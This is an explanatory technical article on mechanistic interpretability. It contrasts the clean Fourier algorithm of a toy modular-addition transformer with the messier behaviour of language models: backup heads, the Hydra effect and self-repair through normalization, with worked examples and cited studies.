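# Phenomena in pretrained language models that toy algorithmic networks lack

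## What a small algorithmic network looks like when taken apart

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computation a neural network performs from its weights and internal activations. Its most complete results come from toy algorithmic networks, which are small networks trained from scratch on one synthetic task with an exact answer, such as adding two numbers modulo a prime. Pretrained language models are transformers trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in very large amounts of natural text, and the same methods give messier results on them. When a researcher removes one component of a language model, other components often compensate for part of the lost performance. Some components make the right answer less likely, much of the internal activity is hard to describe, and the route to an answer can change from one prompt to the next. These effects are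 easiest to see by comparison with a clean case, usually a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113.

### The transformer in brief

A transformer first turns each input token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, using a lookup table called the embedding matrix. From then on it keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step at layer $l$ as

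$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

where $z$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of the attention layer and $m$ the output of the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention layer consists of several attention heads. A head moves information between positions: it gives each position up to the current one a weight, and adds to the current position a weighted mixture of what it copies from the others. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function (the simplest, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero), and adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by the result.

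After the last layer, most models divide the final vector by a number proportional to its size, usually with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. An unembedding matrix then produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Because the residual stream is a running sum, each token's logit splits into one contribution per component if the divisor is held fixed.

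### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to compute $a + b$ modulo 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. The network receives "a b =" and gives its answer at the "=" position. It has one layer, a residual stream of 128 numbers, 4 attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and no LayerNorm. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 passes, with weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. The network memorised its training pairs early but failed on the rest until roughly pass 10,000, when accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. *Progress measures* are quantities, computed from a network's internals, that track a mechanism as it forms. The survey *Understanding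 AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated them most completely.

The finished network treats numbers as angles. Pick a whole number $k$, the frequency, and set $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The number $a$ then sits on a circle at angle $w_k a$, and going past 113 just means going round again. Nanda and colleagues describe the computation in four steps:

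1. The embedding matrix maps $a$ and $b$ to the cosines and sines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, for a few frequencies.
2. Call the two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The attention heads and neurons combine their cosines and sines into those of the summed angle $\alpha+\beta$, which is $w_k(a+b)$. Its cosine is $\cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and its sine is $\sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$.
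3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output matrices compute $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which equals $\cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c$. The factors involving $c$ are constants, so a fixed matrix can do this.
4. The network adds the results for all its frequencies, and that sum is the logit of $c$.

The arithmetic can be done by hand on a clock face, with modulus 12 and frequency 1, so that each hour is 30 degrees. To add 4 and 11, we start with their angles, 120 and 330 degrees, which have cosines −0.5 and 0.87 and sines 0.87 and −0.5. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.5)(0.87) − (0.87)(−0.5) = 0 and a sine of (0.87)(0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1. The corresponding angle is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, which matches 15 modulo 12. In step 3 the candidate 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87 each, so the correct answer wins by only a small margin. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large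 Language Models* (2025) illustrates the same weakness with a correct answer of 13, where 12 and 14 also get high scores.

More frequencies fix this. With frequency 5 each step is 150 degrees, so a neighbouring answer lands almost on the opposite side of the circle:

| Distance of the candidate from the right answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
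| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The gap between the right answer and the runner-up has grown from 0.13 to 1.

The real network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of the 113 steps in a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5, an answer off by 8 scores about 1.4, and one off by 1 scores about −2. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, each ended up with a different set of three or four frequencies.

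Step 2 is awkward for a neural network because it needs products of two inputs, and most of the operations in a transformer are sums. Attention supplies the products because a head can multiply a copied vector, which contains cosines and sines of $a$, by a weight that depends on both numbers. The weight on $a$ is roughly 0.5 plus a multiple of $\cos w_k a - \cos w_k b$ and a similar term in sines. Two of the four heads do this, each at a single frequency. The other two have weights that add up to one and copy nearly the same thing, so together they only amplify the embeddings. The neurons then complete this step, and most of them specialize in one frequency.

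### How well the account holds up

Nanda and colleagues first checked whether the weights have the structure that the algorithm predicts. The matrix that maps neurons to logits should need only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Those ten directions reproduce the matrix with an error of less than 0.55% of its norm (its overall size). The neurons' activity along each direction should follow $\cos w_k(a+b)$ or $\sin w_k(a+b)$, and these functions explain 93 to 98% of its variance. A weighted sum of just five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the 113 × 113 × 113 (about 1.4 million) logits.

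A good fit could still miss what the network relies on, so the researchers also intervened on the network. They measured the effect using the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The intact network's test loss is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

- Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. With the formula's output in place of those neurons' real activity, loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change.
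- Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply.
- Deleting everything except the five frequencies *lowered* the loss, by 70%.
- Removing the ten predicted directions from the neurons' activity pushed the loss to 5.27. Guessing evenly among 113 answers would cost 4.73.

The last two results together are about as strong as evidence gets in this field, because they show that the parts in the account are enough by themselves and that nothing useful remains without them. However, seventy-nine neurons don't fit the formula well, and cutting the path by which the residual stream bypasses the MLP roughly quadruples the loss, though the loss starts so small that accuracy stays the same. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) feeds the network continuous inputs that lie between the ordinary tokens and measures how far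 its internal map departs from an ideal rotation. The paper treats this question about the map's local geometry as separate from the accuracy of the Fourier account.

### Ablation, direct effect, total effect, faithfulness

Ablation means replacing part of a network's activity and watching the output, and the choice of replacement matters. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this noisy and point out that zero is an arbitrary value, because later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation therefore substitutes the average output over a reference set of inputs, which keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different input. This value occurs in practice,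 but any single draw can mislead, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts to average out the noise.

The three kinds of ablation can give different results. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places them on one scale, where 1 is the intact signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal of the opposite answer. Each conventional ablation falls at a point on the scale that depends on the data and that the experimenter doesn't control. The difference is sometimes small. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied attention heads that step from one item of a series to the next. For one head, it attributed 27% of the useful effect to this behaviour with mean ablation and 30% with resampling.

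Once a component has been ablated, there are two different things to measure. The total effect is the change in the output when everything after the component is free to react. The direct effect is the change when everything else stays as it was, so that only the component's own contribution goes missing. McGrath and colleagues write these in the notation of causal inference. Let $Y$ be the logit of interest, $z$ the component's normal output, $z'$ its replacement, and $m$ the normal values of all other components. Then

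$$\text{total effect} = Y(z') - Y(z), \qquad \text{direct effect} = Y(z', m) - Y(z).$$

With the final division held fixed, researchers can calculate the direct effect from the product of the component's output and the token's unembedding weights, without running the ablation. They often report it with the opposite sign, as what the component adds.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a numerical example in which a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If the head's output is replaced with something unrelated while the rest of the model is frozen, the logit drops by about 0.5, which is the head's direct effect. If the rest of the model can respond and the logit drops by only 0.2, which is the total effect, then later computation has restored 0.3. The paper calls this restoration self-repair. Ablating a component also deprives later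 components of their input, so one might have expected extra damage instead. In the addition network, a neuron's direct and total effects are identical because only a fixed matrix follows the neurons.

A circuit is a set of components that is supposed to carry out some behaviour, and its faithfulness is how much of that behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". The full model scores "Mary" above "John" by 3.56 logits on average. The circuit they found falls short of that by 0.46, or 13%, when run alone, so it is 87% faithful. A highly faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model ran two identical mechanisms side by side and needed only one, a circuit containing just one of them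 would pass the test while leaving out the other.

### Four properties of a clean solution

The network uses one algorithm for all inputs. The same five frequencies and identities produce the answer for every pair, including the 70% not in the training data. Small networks differ somewhat in *which* algorithm they find, but a single short procedure still covers the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the known variants and proposes a common description. Whether language models use a single algorithm is in dispute even for plain addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a relative of the circle method, while other researchers see a collection of partial rules. The sections "How language models add numbers", "Shortcuts mistaken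 for general algorithms" and "Circuits that change with the prompt" discuss cases where one algorithm may not cover the whole task.

In the addition network, removing a part also breaks the behaviour. Each of the five frequencies matters, and no backup replaces one that is removed. "Backup heads in GPT-2 small", "Self-repair on ordinary text" and "Why other components compensate" cover models where removing a part does much less damage than its own contribution would suggest.

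Five cosines account for 95% of the variance in the network's output, and a simple formula describes 85% of its neurons. No explanation of a language model covers nearly as much. The main tool there is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. "Rare and weak features" and "What feature dictionaries leave unexplained" describe what these dictionaries miss.

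Finally, Nanda and colleagues report no head or group of neurons that regularly lowers the correct logit. When $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is zero or a multiple of 113, so all five cosines are at their peak of 1, and each enters the sum with a positive weight. The leftover activity does hurt a little, as the 70% improvement from deleting it shows. Language models have both heads and neurons that regularly lower the correct logit (see "Attention heads that suppress copying" and "Neurons that regulate confidence").

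### What is different about training on language

The addition task has one right answer for every input, while natural text rarely determines its next word. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, yet gives it an average probability of only 49%, since "John gave a drink to" can continue in many other ways. A language model therefore has to learn how confident to be as well as which word is most likely. Its training data also contain a few very common words and patterns and many rare ones, whereas the addition network saw all its training pairs at every step. A language model also learns many tasks at once with the same components. Wang and colleagues found heads of a familiar type doing a different job from the one researchers knew them for.

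Language models also differ from the addition network in architecture. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the model McGrath and colleagues studied has 32 layers, so much later computation can respond to what an earlier layer does. Unlike the addition network, nearly all language models also normalize before the output, so a change in one component's output rescales the contributions of all the others.

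Some language models are trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the redundancy they found in GPT-2 small, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout. Nanda and colleagues tried dropout on their small networks. At the lowest rate, the sum of cosines explained 71 to 74% of the variance in the logits, compared with 95% in the main network. Those networks were also slightly worse at addition, and may just have needed longer training.

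## Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In the addition network, deleting any one frequency from the output raised the loss sharply. Wang and colleagues ran a comparable test on GPT-2 small by deleting the three attention heads that write the answer to a simple name puzzle. The model's preference for the right answer fell by only about 5%, because other heads began to write it. This is the earliest known case of self-repair in a language model, and the easiest to follow because the circuit around it is well mapped.

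### How the model picks the right name

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Each sentence introduces two people, repeats one of their names, and stops where the other name should appear, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here "John" is the subject of the second clause and "Mary" is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100. They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one.

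A person could solve the puzzle by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one left. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found does roughly this with 26 heads. Researchers label heads by layer and position within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

Three *duplicate token heads* detect the repeated name by attending from the second "John" to the first. Six other heads detect it in two steps. Two *previous token heads* copy information about each token to the next position, so the position of "went" holds information about "John". Four *induction heads* then use that information to attend from the second "John" to "went". Induction heads normally continue a repeated phrase by raising the logit of the token they attend to, but in this circuit their output indicates that "John" has appeared before, and where.

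Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) work at the last word, "to". They attend mainly to the second "John" and copy forward the information that earlier heads wrote there, which steers the next group of heads away from "John". To test whether this signal carries the name or its position in the sentence, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the substituted signal had an unrelated name but the right position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it had the right name but the other person's position, the difference fell to −0.99, meaning the model preferred "John". The signal therefore carries both, but position has the larger effect.

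Three *name mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also work at the token "to", where they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) also classifies all three as name-copying heads, using only their weights.

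Two more heads attend to the right name but lower its logit (see "Attention heads that suppress copying"). The remaining eight of the 26 heads do very little for the task while the model is intact.

### Eight heads take over

Wang and colleagues found the name movers using path patching, which measures a head's direct effect. They replaced each head's output with its output on a version of the sentence that had three unrelated names, and kept the later heads frozen.

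Every type of head in the circuit had several members, so *Interpretability in the Wild* checked for missed name movers by knocking out all three known ones at once. It used mean ablation, with averages over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When the paper repeated path patching on the ablated model, heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. It kept the eight strongest that did not already belong to another group and called them *backup name mover heads*. The paper describes the cut-off as arbitrary, though the exact choice of heads made little difference to the circuit.

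"Backup" suggests spare copies of the name movers, but only half of them look like that in the intact model:

- 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend to the right name and copy it, much as the name movers do.
- 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, which does little to separate them.
- 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it, so it favours the wrong name.
- 9.7 seems to follow the subject of each clause, which here means copying "John" as well.

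These eight heads don't account for all of the compensation. The two heads that normally lower the right name's logit lowered it less after the knockout, and one of them (10.7) began to raise it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating heads they could test oppose the name movers in the intact model too. The section "Why other components compensate" discusses this claim.

Backups also cause trouble for the usual test of a circuit. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit with no backups and no negative heads, and it came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. That is closer than the 26-head circuit, which misses by 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the backups look like dead weight. They therefore added a second criterion, *completeness*, which asks whether the circuit and the full model still agree after the same heads are removed from both. Write $F$ for the average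 logit difference, $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit and $K$ for any set of heads in the circuit. The incompleteness score is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

and it should be small for every $K$. The smaller circuit fails when $K$ is a whole class of heads, since the full model copes much better with the loss. The 26-head circuit passes that test, but it isn't complete. A search that chose heads one at a time to make the score as large as possible found sets with scores up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

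### Scoring heads by how much their effect grows

Finding the backup heads took a second round of path patching, aimed at the two names in the puzzle. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general method, CoAx, that doesn't require the right answer. The researcher supplies a set of heads $S$ to remove, and CoAx ranks every other head by how much more it matters once $S$ is gone.

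Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model and $z_A$ the logits after ablating a set of heads $A$. The score of a head $u$ is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}).$$

The first term is the size of the change in logits from ablating $u$ when $S is already missing, and the second is the size of the change when $S$ is present. $\mathcal{E}$ measures size as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gives it. This ignores any shift that moves all logits equally, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. A head whose ablation has an equally large effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

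The subtraction is needed because a backup can be invisible while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues prove this with a tiny constructed model whose logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [q + (1-q)\,a_b]\,w.$$

Here $w$ is the push towards the answer, $q$ is 1 if the main heads are present and 0 if they are not, and $a_b$ is the activity of the backup, normally 1. With the main heads present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does, so ablating the backup has no effect and its gradient is zero. A head connected to nothing can have the same activity, gradient and effect, so no score built from those three quantities can tell the two apart. Without the main heads, the bracket becomes $a_b$. Ablating the backup then removes all of $w$, while ablating the unconnected head still has no effect.

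Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute even in the intact model, together adding 0.57 to the logit difference. Removing the three name movers, which had been adding 2.52, lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' total contribution rose to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. About half of the compensation among the heads therefore came from outside the group of backups that Wang and colleagues had named.

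Ablating the groups separately and together shows how the redundancy hides:

| Heads ablated | Sum of the drops when ablated one at a time | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either the name movers or the backups does little harm, but removing both does 1.9 times as much harm as the single-head results would predict. The backups' response also matters, because with the name movers removed, holding the eight backups at their normal outputs so that they couldn't respond reduced performance by a further 0.57.

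### How well the score finds the backups

Gong and colleagues measure success by ROC-AUC (AUC), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen true backup above a randomly chosen other head. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. With 8 backups and 133 other candidates, there are 1,064 such pairs. CoAx reaches 0.941, so it ranks about 1,000 of them correctly. The best of the standard scores read from the intact model, a gradient-based estimate of each head's importance, reaches 0.665, or about 710 pairs.

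That comparison is a little unfair, because only CoAx uses information about which heads were removed. A closer control ranks heads by their effect after the removal and skips the subtraction. It reaches 0.758, so most of the advantage comes from comparing the two conditions. Gong and colleagues also tested whether the result depends on which heads are removed. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, size of the change in the output, and depth in the network. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

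The AUC of 0.941 should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, AUC measures the whole ranking, and with so few true backups it can be high even when the top of the list is mixed. Only four of the eight backups are in CoAx's top eight, and about six are in its top 20. (The other heads near the top may be real compensators that Wang and colleagues' cut-off left out, in which case the score understates how well CoAx does.) Second, backups are easier to find in the intact model than the 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers across inputs reaches 0.93 without ablation. This doesn't contradict the proof, which only covers scores computed from one head at a time, but it does mean the real backups are less hidden than those in the constructed model.

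The activity-based ranking is worse at reproducing what the backups do, though. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers plus each method's top eight heads, then compared the logit difference with the one that results from removing the documented backups. The CoAx selection was off by 0.99 and the activity-based selection by 1.79. An error of 0.99 is still large for a quantity that starts at 2.57, and random sets of eight heads did only slightly worse than CoAx, at 1.24.

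### Why 5% in one study and 11% in the other

A drop of 0.28 from 2.57 is 11%, about twice what Wang and colleagues reported for removing the same three heads. The two experiments differ in at least two ways. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, while Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. Gong and colleagues also used a single sentence template for their main results, and the intact model starts from a lower logit difference on it (2.57 against 3.56). Either difference could explain the gap, and neither paper tests them separately. The ranking of heads is less sensitive to the ablation method, and CoAx's AUC rises to 0.974 with mean ablation.

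### Looking for backups elsewhere

GPT-2 small on IOI is still the only case with a published list of backup heads to check against, so tests on other models have to be indirect. Gong and colleagues tested eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on continuing a random token sequence that has already appeared once, which is a simpler behaviour than IOI. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads and used CoAx to choose ten more to remove. In every model, removing all fourteen did more damage than removing the four plus ten random heads, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

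Random heads are a weak baseline, however. Selecting heads by a gradient-based score from the intact model caused slightly more damage on average than CoAx did (6.9 times the damage from random heads, against 6.7). Taking the next ten induction heads beat CoAx in three of the eight models. The experiment shows that the selected heads matter jointly with the first four, but heads that were active all along would also pass this test. In a more direct test, Gong and colleagues froze each head to measure how much it contributes to the repair, and compared this with its CoAx score. The two agreed in direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

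Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for backups in a different behaviour and found almost none. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, they examined how models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for someone like an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" for something like a storm. In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, they ranked the connections between components by a gradient-based importance score and kept the smallest set that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence.

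They removed this circuit and ran the same search on what was left. If a compact backup existed, the search should have found a second set of connections that restored the behaviour. The best replacement in any of the four models recovered 0.04% of the difference. This result alone isn't very informative, because the circuits were large (over 42,000 low-level connections in Llama) and removing so much could disable any backup too. But when they removed only the 20 most important connections, the best replacement still recovered only 1.6% to 5.6%.

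GPT-2 small has clear backups for one behaviour, but this search found no compact ones for another. Where the cuts were made may partly explain the difference. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10 of 12, and when they are removed, the name "Mary" is still available for other heads to copy. One of the most important connections in the animacy circuits runs from the input into the first MLP, and later components may have no other good source for the information it supplies. Punzo and colleagues also warn that their search could miss a backup spread thinly over many connections, or one that shows up only with a different measure of the behaviour.

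## Self-repair on ordinary text

The backup heads in GPT-2 small were found using one kind of sentence, so they could have been a quirk of that model or that kind of sentence. McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a much larger model completing factual statements. Rushing and Nanda then tested several model families on text like their training data and found that self-repair was common, but far messier than in the name puzzle.

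### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, and 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt stops just before the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". For each prompt, they measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's most likely next token, and used resample ablation to measure the layer's total effect. They centred the logits by subtracting the average over the vocabulary, which removes any shift that all tokens share.

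The total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect on most prompts and in most layers, and the two were only weakly correlated. The total effect would have been at least as large if ablation mostly did extra damage downstream.

To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every other layer. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They note that the name is loose, since sometimes only one layer compensates and the ablation still does some harm on average. In the intact model, several late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token, which they call erasure. With the attention layer ablated, these layers lowered it by less.

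Adding up these changes gives the compensation for ablating a layer:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later attention layers}} \Delta\text{DE} \;+ \sum_{\text{later MLP layers}} \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in a layer's direct effect. How the two measures of importance relate depends on depth:

- Early attention layers have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because later layers depend on what they write.
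- The last layers have only a direct effect, because little comes after them that could respond.
- At middle depths, the compensation rises roughly in proportion to the direct effect and restores about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that adds 2 to the logit would then cost the model only about 0.6 when removed.

The relationship is strongest at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explains 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response there comes from MLP layers erasing less. For ablations earlier in the network, later attention layers account for more of the response.

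Growing attention layers and relaxing MLPs both shrink the total effect, but for different reasons. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which a component receives input $u$ and outputs $x = u$, and the final output is $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $f$ is the later computation. Under erasure, $f = -x$. Under self-repair, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is set to zero. Removing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, so ablating $x$ and measuring only the output can't distinguish them. Under erasure, $f$ always cancels $x$, so $y$ is 0 even before the ablation and the component never affects the answer, while under self-repair $y$ stays at $u$ because $f$ replaces the missing $x$.

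### Single heads on ordinary text

The Chinchilla results come from narrow prompts and from removing whole layers, which is a drastic thing to do to a network. Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time instead. Their models were from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, and most of their text came from The Pile, the public collection on which Pythia was trained. With Pythia-1B they used a million tokens. They tracked the centred logit of the token that actually came next, whether or not the model thought it likely. Self-repair, which came to 0.3 in the earlier example of a head that adds 0.5, is in general

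$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in that logit after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which has almost no direct effect on the right token, so $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is roughly minus the original direct effect. If a helpful head has negative self-repair, the logit has fallen by more than the head was adding. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and leave it aside.

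The definition distinguishes self-repair from redundancy. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the correct answer's logit, either is enough to produce that answer, and neither reacts to the other. Removing one lowers the logit by 1 but leaves the answer unchanged. Self-repair is zero, though anyone who looks only at the answer could mistake this for repair. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks in which two or more components carry the same signal. Ablating any one of them doesn't change the network's decision, but replacing its activity with activity from another input does. This looks like self-repair, although the networks have no repair mechanism.

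Each head matters on only a small share of tokens. To avoid averaging over noise, Rushing and Nanda measured each head's repair on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. In every model family, the model partly compensated for the ablation of many later-layer heads, but the logit still fell by a small, noticeable amount.

The amount of self-repair differs between heads, so a simple rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70%" doesn't hold. It also varies greatly from token to token for a single head. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 of Pythia-410M are repaired on average, but on individual tokens the logit can fall by far less or far more than the average suggests. Sometimes repair overshoots, so that removing a helpful head *raises* the correct logit. Head 20.14 has a sizeable direct effect on some tokens, but that effect has no clear relation to what happens when the head is ablated.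 McGrath and colleagues had seen the same lack of correlation with whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda found that ablating heads instead did not give the cleaner results they had expected.

Self-repair also occurred for some attention heads in Pythia's last layer, even though no head or neuron comes after them. In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer process the same input in parallel, so the last layer's MLP does not receive the heads' output.

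### Repair by the final normalization

In that case, only the final normalization can change, because its divisor $S$ grows and shrinks with the residual stream. If ablating a head makes the stream smaller, the new divisor $S'$ is smaller than $S$, and every remaining contribution to the logits becomes larger in magnitude.

The size of the effect follows in a few lines. Let $r$ be the final residual stream (after the centring that LayerNorm also does), $L$ the unembedding direction of the right token, and $\Delta H$ the change in the head's output. Before the ablation the logit is $\langle r, L\rangle / S$, and afterwards it is $\langle r + \Delta H, L\rangle / S'$. Multiplying and dividing by $S$, then subtracting the old logit, gives

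$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

The first term is the boost to the original logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, slightly magnified. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the stream shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Self-repair is −0.21 + 0.5 = 0.29, more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has changed its output.

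The same numbers show how a repair can overshoot. Subtracting $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ from the formula leaves $(S/S' - 1)(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}})$, which depends mainly on the logit that remains and hardly at all on the head's own contribution. With the ratio fixed at 1.02 and the logit at 15:

| Head's direct effect | Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | Repair as a share of the direct effect |
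|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.72 | 0.28 | 28% |
| 0.5 | −0.21 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 0.2 | +0.10 | 0.30 | 148% |

In the last row, removing a head that was helping raises the right token's logit. Removing a real head with a larger output will usually shrink the stream more, so the ratio won't stay constant, but even a small change in scale can outweigh a small direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream shrinks because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions. Removing a vector that points the same way as the stream shortens it, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again. They measured the ratio for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. It was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

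To estimate how much normalization matters overall, they added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLPs and attributed the remaining repair to normalization. In many layers, this averaged about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a sign that the mechanism exists and matters, and warn against reading it as a precise quantity. The raw percentages were too extreme to average meaningfully, so they capped each token's figure between 0 and 100%. An average of 30% could then mean that normalization restores about a third of the loss on every token, or that it restores more than the whole loss on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. The paper also sometimes describes the figure as a share of all *repair*, which is different. If total repair were 60% of the direct effect, normalization would account for half of it.

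How much this kind of repair affects the model's predictions depends on the other tokens' logits, because a smaller scale raises every positive logit. Suppose the runner-up in the example above has a logit of 13 and the head doesn't affect it. The gap between the two tokens starts at 2 and would fall to 1.5 without the rescaling, but falls to 1.53 with it. A repair of 0.29 in the logit is a repair of only 0.03 in the gap, so experiments scored by a logit difference, such as those on the name puzzle, will show much less of it.

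Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found another reason to think of self-repair as a side effect. They replaced the divisors in GPT-2 models with fixed numbers, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuned after each replacement. GPT-2 small ended with a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, compared with 3.01 for a copy that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalization. A model with a fixed final divisor can't repair itself by rescaling, yet this model predicts text nearly as well as the copy that can.

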